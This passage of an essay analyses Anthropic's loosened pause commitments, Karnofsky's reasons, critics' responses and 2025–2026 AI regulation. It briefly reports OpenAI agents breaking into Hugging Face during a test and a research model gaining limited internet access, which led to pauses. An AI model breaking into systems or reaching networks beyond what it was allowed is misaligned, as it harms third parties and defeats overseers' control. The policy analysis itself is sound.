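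A promise to delay survives in an appendix about competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, for as long as it believes it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models, or close to them, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk | To match or exceed their overall protection | Yes, until it does |
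| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

These promises do not cover the most likely case, a close race with at least one careless competitor. In such a race, Anthropic is not clearly ahead and its rivals are not all safe, so it has no obligation to delay. Critics of RSPs had worried about this scenario since 2023.

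Revisions since then have strengthened the commitments in some places and weakened them in others. In version 3.1, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix does not cover, which it described as a clarification. Version 3.2 let the Trust demand an outside review and approve the reviewers. In version 3.4, Anthropic ruled that AI research would not count as automated if overall progress were steady or slowing, even if AI tools made progress dramatically faster than it would have been without them. That case might well have counted under the wording of version 3.1, so within five months of making its remaining promises to delay, Anthropic had narrowed the trigger for them.

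### Karnofsky's reasons

Karnofsky had been pushing for the change since February 2025 and took significant responsibility for it. His most troubling reason concerned honesty inside the company, because declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic into a ruinous pause that he thought would have little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track, though he did not think anyone had made an unreasonable judgment.

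This testimony is persuasive because it reflects badly on his employer. But the pressure came both from the penalty for crossing a threshold and from letting the company that faced the penalty judge whether it had crossed. Anthropic removed most of the penalty. It could have kept the penalty and let outsiders make the judgment, as Anthony Aguirre had wanted in 2023. Karnofsky answers that nobody has much experience with such reviews and that suitable reviewers are hard to find, partly because Anthropic's staff have friends throughout the AI safety community and might become major donors to the organisations that would do the reviewing. Those difficulties explain a delay in giving outsiders this power, but they are a weaker reason to remove the penalty first.

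He also thought the old goals were unreachable. People generally understood the higher levels to require security against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have that security by then without a pause, potentially lasting years, or a slowdown that amounted to one. Staff preparing for ASL-4 could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make small improvements and hope the requirement wouldn't apply until later. He argued that ambitious but achievable goals would lead to more progress.

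He is probably right about motivation, and the ASL-3 classifiers are evidence for his view. But if his argument justified dropping the pause, it would rule out any conditional pause, since such a pause is meant to apply when protections are missing. In 2023, Karnofsky suspected that security against states would be unachievable if transformative AI came very soon, and he expected companies to "figure something out" if no regulation had arrived by then. When that situation began to look real, Anthropic removed its promise to pause.

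His remaining reasons concern what a pause by one company would achieve. He thought that if Anthropic paused in the grey zone, it would look deluded, and other developers would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He rejected the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which every player would prefer that all of them hold back, because he believed that some companies close behind the leaders, which he declined to name, would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. He also thought that the leading company can most credibly propose a mutual slowdown, so a company that had fallen behind by pausing would have less influence over any such agreement.

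Williams and Freund largely accepted this, though their first reaction was "rather negative". They thought Anthropic could pause and fall behind, keep the promise and later use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly and offer more transparency. They preferred the last option, because a company planning to use the escape clause has a reason to understate how much risk it adds. But they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because disclosing high risk in a Risk Report would not cause as much alarm as a pause. They also thought Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

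Chris Painter of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky's grey zone describes the same situation. If evidence of danger builds slowly, any threshold will seem somewhat arbitrary to the people who have to stop at it, but without one they may never find a good time to stop.

Habryka called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, though he wanted the company to stop scaling and campaign for a pause on other grounds. He objected that people had relied on the promise, and thought Anthropic should answer for breaking it. Mowshowitz also preferred an open retreat to a silent one. He expected Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as an excuse for going ahead at almost any level of risk, and promised to say publicly that he was wrong if the company ever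 paused for an extended period when doing so did it real harm.

### Is this what Karnofsky argued in 2023?

Karnofsky says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of RSPs. The three core goals he lists are pushing companies to build protections, trying out practices that regulators could adopt, and building agreement about the risks. On LessWrong, he pointed to the passage in *We're Not Ready* where he hoped that broad agreement on conditional pauses would lead to regulation. He argued that if he had been counting on companies to pause voluntarily, he would have written that voluntary pauses had become more likely.

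One reader cited a later report in which Karnofsky defined if-then commitments. In it, a company promises that, if needed, "we will delay AI deployment and/or development" until its protections are ready. The reader thought it would be odd if this meant "unless others are not delaying" without saying so. Karnofsky replied that the same report recommends escape clauses for that situation. The texts support him on this point. Habryka, among the angriest critics of the change, found Karnofsky's own statements to him clear and consistent over time.

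Habryka's complaint was about other Anthropic employees, who he says told him on more than a dozen occasions that the RSP tied the company to the mast, meaning that it had bound itself in advance so that it could not give in to temptation later. Some said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the model weights from state-backed hackers. These conversations were private, but Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee Mowshowitz quotes, agreed that many colleagues had presented the commitments in 2023 and 2024 as far more ironclad than they turned out to be. Thomas called this poor judgment and admitted that he shared in it. Hubinger maintained that he had only ever said the lines were clear, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka answered that the condition that mattered in the end was whether the leadership thought pausing was a good idea.

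Karnofsky conceded that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had made a binding promise. He wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had known how hard it would be to loosen. He said he had always expected fundamental changes and would never have agreed that only the details would change.

Karnofsky did not break a promise of his own, and he had always seen regulation as the way to enforce a pause. But in 2023 he recommended RSPs to people who wanted a pause on the grounds that the policies would establish wide agreement about when to stop. Readers could reasonably assume that this agreement would include Anthropic, the first company to adopt an RSP. Karnofsky now says that no frontier company will pause or slow down significantly because of such a policy, and that unilateral commitments were never a good idea. A reader who had known this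 in 2023 would have had much less reason to accept RSPs as a compromise. Campos and Habryka came closer than Hubinger to predicting what Anthropic would do.

### Pauses in 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice in 2026. Axios reported that in August, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a second halt, from 20 September to 1 October, to the training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI resumed the work with frontier training cut off from the live internet.

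These pauses are evidence against the idea that a developer cannot stop while its competitors continue. But they were short and followed undisputed incidents, and OpenAI could tell what needed fixing. A company in the grey zone has no such incident and may need years to develop the missing protection, so eleven days in the autumn of 2026 are little evidence of whether it would stop.

Most of Karnofsky's objections also apply only to a company that pauses alone. In Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue between a supporter and an opponent of a pause, the opponent keeps objecting that China would race ahead. Each time, the supporter answers that the proposal is for the US and China both to slow the training of new models, while people go on using existing ones. The supporter admits that China might refuse, or agree and then cheat, and would rather debate those problems.

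Karnofsky would not want Anthropic to proceed with high-risk systems if an industry-wide pause looked possible. But under Anthropic's competitor appendix, a company without a clear lead has to delay only once it has strong evidence that all its closest rivals are already careful. If they all adopted this rule, each could wait indefinitely for the others. Anthropic wrote that the best arrangement would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

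## Would company policies lead to regulation sooner than calls for a pause?

If companies will not keep a promise to pause once pausing becomes costly, most of the value of RSPs must come from how governments use them. Karnofsky and the advocates of an immediate pause all wanted regulation, but they disagreed about whether working company policies or an open demand to stop would bring it sooner.

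### How company practice was supposed to become law

In September 2023, METR expected more than one developer to have a reasonably strong RSP within a few months. Outsiders would compare and criticise the policies while the companies found out which tests and protections worked. Regulators could then adopt the practices and hire the people who had run them. METR expected outsiders to demand more than the companies had imposed on themselves, so the law would start from the policies and go further.

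Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the design of RSPs, gave a fuller account the following month in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He argued that published policies would show legislators what companies already did, which could help them write and justify a law. The policies would also give critics something specific to attack and make it more respectable to believe that AI might need serious precautions.

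Christiano wrote that he would have had significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they made regulation harder. Like Karnofsky, he thought a durable, global pause that covered hardware would reduce the risk further, but he considered it unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He guessed that very good RSPs could cut the risk perhaps tenfold, but that a lot of risk would remain.

Karnofsky had little evidence about the politics, as he more or less admitted. He was not a policy expert and relied on his impression that policy experts broadly agreed with him. He had mostly seen RSPs discussed in settings where the likely alternative was less action. That doesn't tell us much about the critics' alternative, in which the same people would have spent the same effort asking governments to slow AI down.

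### The charge of concealed views

In October 2023, Connor Leahy and a co-author who signed as Gabe accused the AI safety community of "publicly lying". Their essay, *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, is about people who privately thought that work on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans at most mental work) should stop, but considered a stop infeasible. These people asked for something milder and kept quiet about their stronger belief so that others would take the milder request seriously.

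Leahy and Gabe argued that this silence reinforces itself, because everyone who keeps quiet makes the belief look rarer and so harder for others to state. People had told them many times that most of the community, especially those close to Open Philanthropy, did not want a stop. They said Dario Amodei had used Anthropic's RSP to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position. They also objected to METR's description of RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground".

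Christiano replied that he had never hidden his views and often told people that building AI later and more slowly would be safer. Another commenter compared supporting RSPs to campaigning for a $15 minimum wage while preferring $20, which is dishonest only if the campaigner misstates that preference. Others doubted that so many people secretly wanted a stop. One thought that RSPs could bring the risk below 5% if a regulator enforced them well, partly by halting development where necessary, and someone who believes that can sincerely prefer RSPs.

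The charge fits Karnofsky poorly, since he published his wish for a global pause that same month. One commenter gave a better example, recalling a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which a senator quoted Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, calling superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The senator then asked about jobs, and Altman kept to that subject in his answer. When another witness pointed out that Altman had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that "we cause significant harm to the world".

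At another hearing, a senator asked Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, what risk AGI posed. Matheny said he didn't know, and recommended audits and controls on large amounts of computing power. One commenter thought this badly understated Matheny's real views, while another thought it was an exaggeration to call "I don't know" a lie.

A commenter who had interviewed people in AI policy for a grant evaluation explained why those people were so careful. They talked about bioweapons more than AI takeover because they expected officials to find them more plausible. They also feared that newcomers might "poison the well". If amateurs pitch a licensing scheme badly, staffers associate the idea with fools, and an established group that proposes something similar six months later has to overcome that association. The commenter thought the effect was real, but suspected that the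 resulting caution kept the range of acceptable opinion from widening.

The political part of Leahy and Gabe's argument holds even if nobody lied. A legislator who hears twenty experts recommend RSPs and two recommend a stop will reasonably conclude that a stop is a fringe idea, even if most of the twenty would prefer one. Karnofsky's essay corrects that impression only for people who read it.

### The fear of false reassurance

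METR's October 2023 edit was partly a response to this fear. The original text, which survives in *ARC Evals Responsible Scaling Policies*, called RSPs "one of the most promising paths forward" and used the heading "A pragmatic middle ground". METR changed the heading to "Broad appeal" and added that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend RSPs as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky agreed that early communications could have made this clearer.

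The name "responsible scaling policies" also drew objections. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023), Simeon Campos expected the framework to do harm by default. He said that some experts put the catastrophic risk from ASL-3 systems at 1%, and he thought that if they were right, "catastrophic scaling" would be the honest name. Christiano also doubted that "responsible" was the right word, and Karnofsky leaned toward agreeing.

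Another commenter on *We're Not Ready* worried that companies have more reason to pass a test than to make sure their systems are safe. Without a mature science of alignment, the commenter argued, every test is an imperfect measure of safety, so a dangerous model could pass and look safe.

Campaigners later had the same worry about legislation. One suspected that SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, had spread the idea that annual safety reports from companies could largely deal with the danger.

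### What the laws require

California enacted a different bill, SB 53, in September 2025, two years after Anthropic's first RSP. Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act requires developers to write and follow safety frameworks. In Europe, the AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice gives them one way to meet those duties. The table draws on AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) for the text of the California law and on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* for the Code's safety rules.

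| | SB 53 | EU Code, safety chapter |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | Providers of models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Legal force | Binding, with civil penalties | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The company | The company, which must justify them |
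| If the risk is too high | The company follows its own framework | The company adds protections and reassesses the risk before it proceeds |
| Changing the framework | Publish the new version and a justification within 30 days | Record what changed and why |

California's SB 53 supports part of the theory that company practice sets a minimum for law. In the bill's findings, legislators noted that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough to protect the public. Legislators treated the voluntary policies as a reason to legislate, as Karnofsky and Christiano had hoped, which counts against the fear that governments would look at RSPs and do nothing.

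But Karnofsky had also worried that governments might simply write company policies into law, and SB 53 comes close to that. A large developer must comply with its own framework and must not make false statements about it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These requirements don't limit how much risk a developer may take. A company that has promised to pause can delete the promise if it publishes its reasons, so it can weaken its legal obligations by lowering its own standards.

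After Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy, a critic asked Karnofsky how these laws differed from the kind that would have prevented the change. Unlike these laws, a law that prevented the change would have to set the thresholds and protections itself, or let a regulator set them.

Karnofsky had written that no law had come close to requiring ambitious, specific protections or a pause under certain circumstances. The critic cited Measure 4.2 of the EU Code, under which companies "will only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. The critic is right about the wording. Development includes training, so a company that follows the Code must pause training whenever it cannot determine that the risks are acceptable.

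In substance, Karnofsky is closer to the truth, because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk and judges whether it has met them. Companies do face more outside pressure in Europe than in California. Their frameworks must be "state-of-the-art", and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission can demand information, gain access to models or order recalls. Whether the Code ever stops a training run depends on how hard officials challenge the companies' criteria. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter thought the EU's AI Office needed many more staff, including 100 in its safety unit.

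RSPs also did more to shape the Code than to bring it about, since the Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, before any company had an RSP.

By 2026 Karnofsky had a more modest version of the theory. He had found that policymakers cared a great deal about whether a safety practice would slow the industry, and that they could much more easily require what developers already did. He now hoped that companies would adopt more and more protections that did not slow them down, and that laws would gradually make these compulsory. A pause cannot become law this way, because its purpose is to slow companies down. Karnofsky also wanted companies to keep recommending stricter rules for the whole industry, though one commenter compared this to preaching veganism while eating meat.

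### Karnofsky and Habryka in 2026

In the LessWrong discussion of version 3.0, Karnofsky and Oliver Habryka argued about which political strategy had proved right over the previous three years. Habryka thought AI safety advocates had faced a choice in 2023 between telling policymakers that AI was already advancing too fast and developing tests and company commitments that might later become law. He estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had gone into the tests and commitments, and he saw almost no political movement from them. He said he had never heard a plausible proposal for connecting a capability test to a legal requirement.

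Habryka wanted governments to slow AI by whatever means they had, such as liability for harm, taxes on AI chips, strict audits or moratoriums on new data centres. He was not defending a campaign for a sudden pause, which he had never thought feasible in 2023. He judged a rule by how much it reduces the growth of AI capabilities now and how well it prepares for reducing it further. He cited two signs of progress, the liability provisions of SB 1047 and the calls by Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress for a data-centre moratorium, though he thought many of those calls rested on confused environmental claims.

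Karnofsky answered that political will to slow AI had fallen well short of his hopes and that some founding hopes of RSPs "look untenable now", but he thought the same evidence was even worse for the movement to pause immediately. He also thought Habryka was comparing something broad with something narrow. Comparing only laws, he counted SB 53 and parts of the EU Code as based on RSPs, and found none that explicitly aimed to slow AI. Comparing general calls for direct regulation with the general practice of testing models and adding protections, he saw more movement on testing, both in law and inside companies. He allowed that someone with a different picture of the risk might consider all of that movement worthless.

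Both men cited European law in support of their own position. Habryka counted the AI Act as direct regulation because its duties apply to every frontier developer at once, whether or not a model has failed a test. Karnofsky counted the Code as an RSP-like policy. The Code's text supports Karnofsky's reading and also answers Habryka's complaint about missing proposals, because it requires companies to define tiers of risk and describe the protections each tier would need. By Habryka's own measure, though, neither strategy had achieved much. Neither man named a law that had noticeably slowed frontier AI, and the measures Habryka cited as progress had not become law.

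They also disagreed about how much effort RSPs had diverted from other work. Karnofsky said that work on testing models predated RSPs and had other uses, and that most people in AI safety worked on neither testing nor RSPs. Habryka first said that most safety work at Anthropic in 2024 and 2025 had revolved around the RSP, then lowered his estimate to 15 or 20%. The smaller figure weakens his case, because people who would have done much the same work without RSPs were not diverted from campaigning for slower AI.

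Evan Hubinger conceded more than Karnofsky did. In 2023 he had argued that RSPs would work largely by turning into regulation, but he later wrote that this was "extremely unlikely to happen" and that version 3.0 relied on transparency instead. SB 53 suggests he was too pessimistic, unless he meant regulation that can stop a company. If he did, the record so far supports him.

Karnofsky also wrote that, in hindsight, the 2023 global pause he had wished for would have been worse on the merits than one at about the point where Anthropic's original policy implied a pause. Researchers would have lost many chances to learn from later models, and the earlier pause would have prevented almost no additional catastrophic risk.

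This is compatible with his wish in 2023 for an immediate pause, since it can be right to refuse a gamble that would have paid off. But Karnofsky was comparing a pause in 2023 with a later one that he no longer expected and whose trigger he had just helped to remove. No pause followed, and he did not say whether pausing in 2023 would have been worse than not pausing.

Habryka thought a short pause in 2023 would have been useful mainly for making later pauses more likely. Ideally, he would have halted progress at roughly the capabilities he expected in early 2027, but nobody was close to coordinating that, so he wanted to stop as soon as possible. *AI pause: the case for ASAP* also questions the idea that people have a limited supply of political support, or "pausing credit", that they should save for the most dangerous moment.

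### The calls for slower development in late 2026

One critic of version 3.0 had complained that Anthropic treated political will as something outside its control. The critic argued that developers had a duty to create it, and that Amodei should tell the public that a pause was possible and desirable. Within months, industry figures did part of what the critic wanted. On 28 July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and Axios reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call.

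In November Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Developers would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their labs, and the government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. A critic of Christiano's had said the same of RSPs in 2023.

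The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, replied that it would prefer an early pause. It estimated that the waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, roughly the length of one wait. Evaluators could do useful work in that time, but the delay would barely help with security against state-backed hackers, which might take years to achieve.

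American voters might accept more regulation. AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll cited by Our World in Data, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These results are consistent with surveys that one of Karnofsky's readers cited in 2023, but they don't show how many voters would accept the downsides of a pause. The same reader thought moral stigma could shut down the industry without any law, but nothing like that has happened.

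Amodei's plan gives some support to both strategies. It would let the government block risky training, which is a form of conditional pause and much closer to what Karnofsky wanted from regulation in 2023 than anything in SB 53. Its waiting period resembles the direct slowing that Habryka favours, because it would apply to any much stronger model regardless of safety test results. Neither strategy clearly produced the plan. More capable models and a summer of security incidents probably did more to change minds in the industry, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

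The industry's change of tone weakens the case for reticence. In 2023, policy advisers feared that they would lose credibility if they spoke plainly about extreme risks. Three years later, the heads of the largest AI companies were asking for a slowdown, and Sacks accused them of serving their own interests rather than dismissing them as cranks. But advisers without a company behind them might have been received worse in 2023, when the models were far weaker. As of early December 2026, Amodei's plan was still only a proposal.
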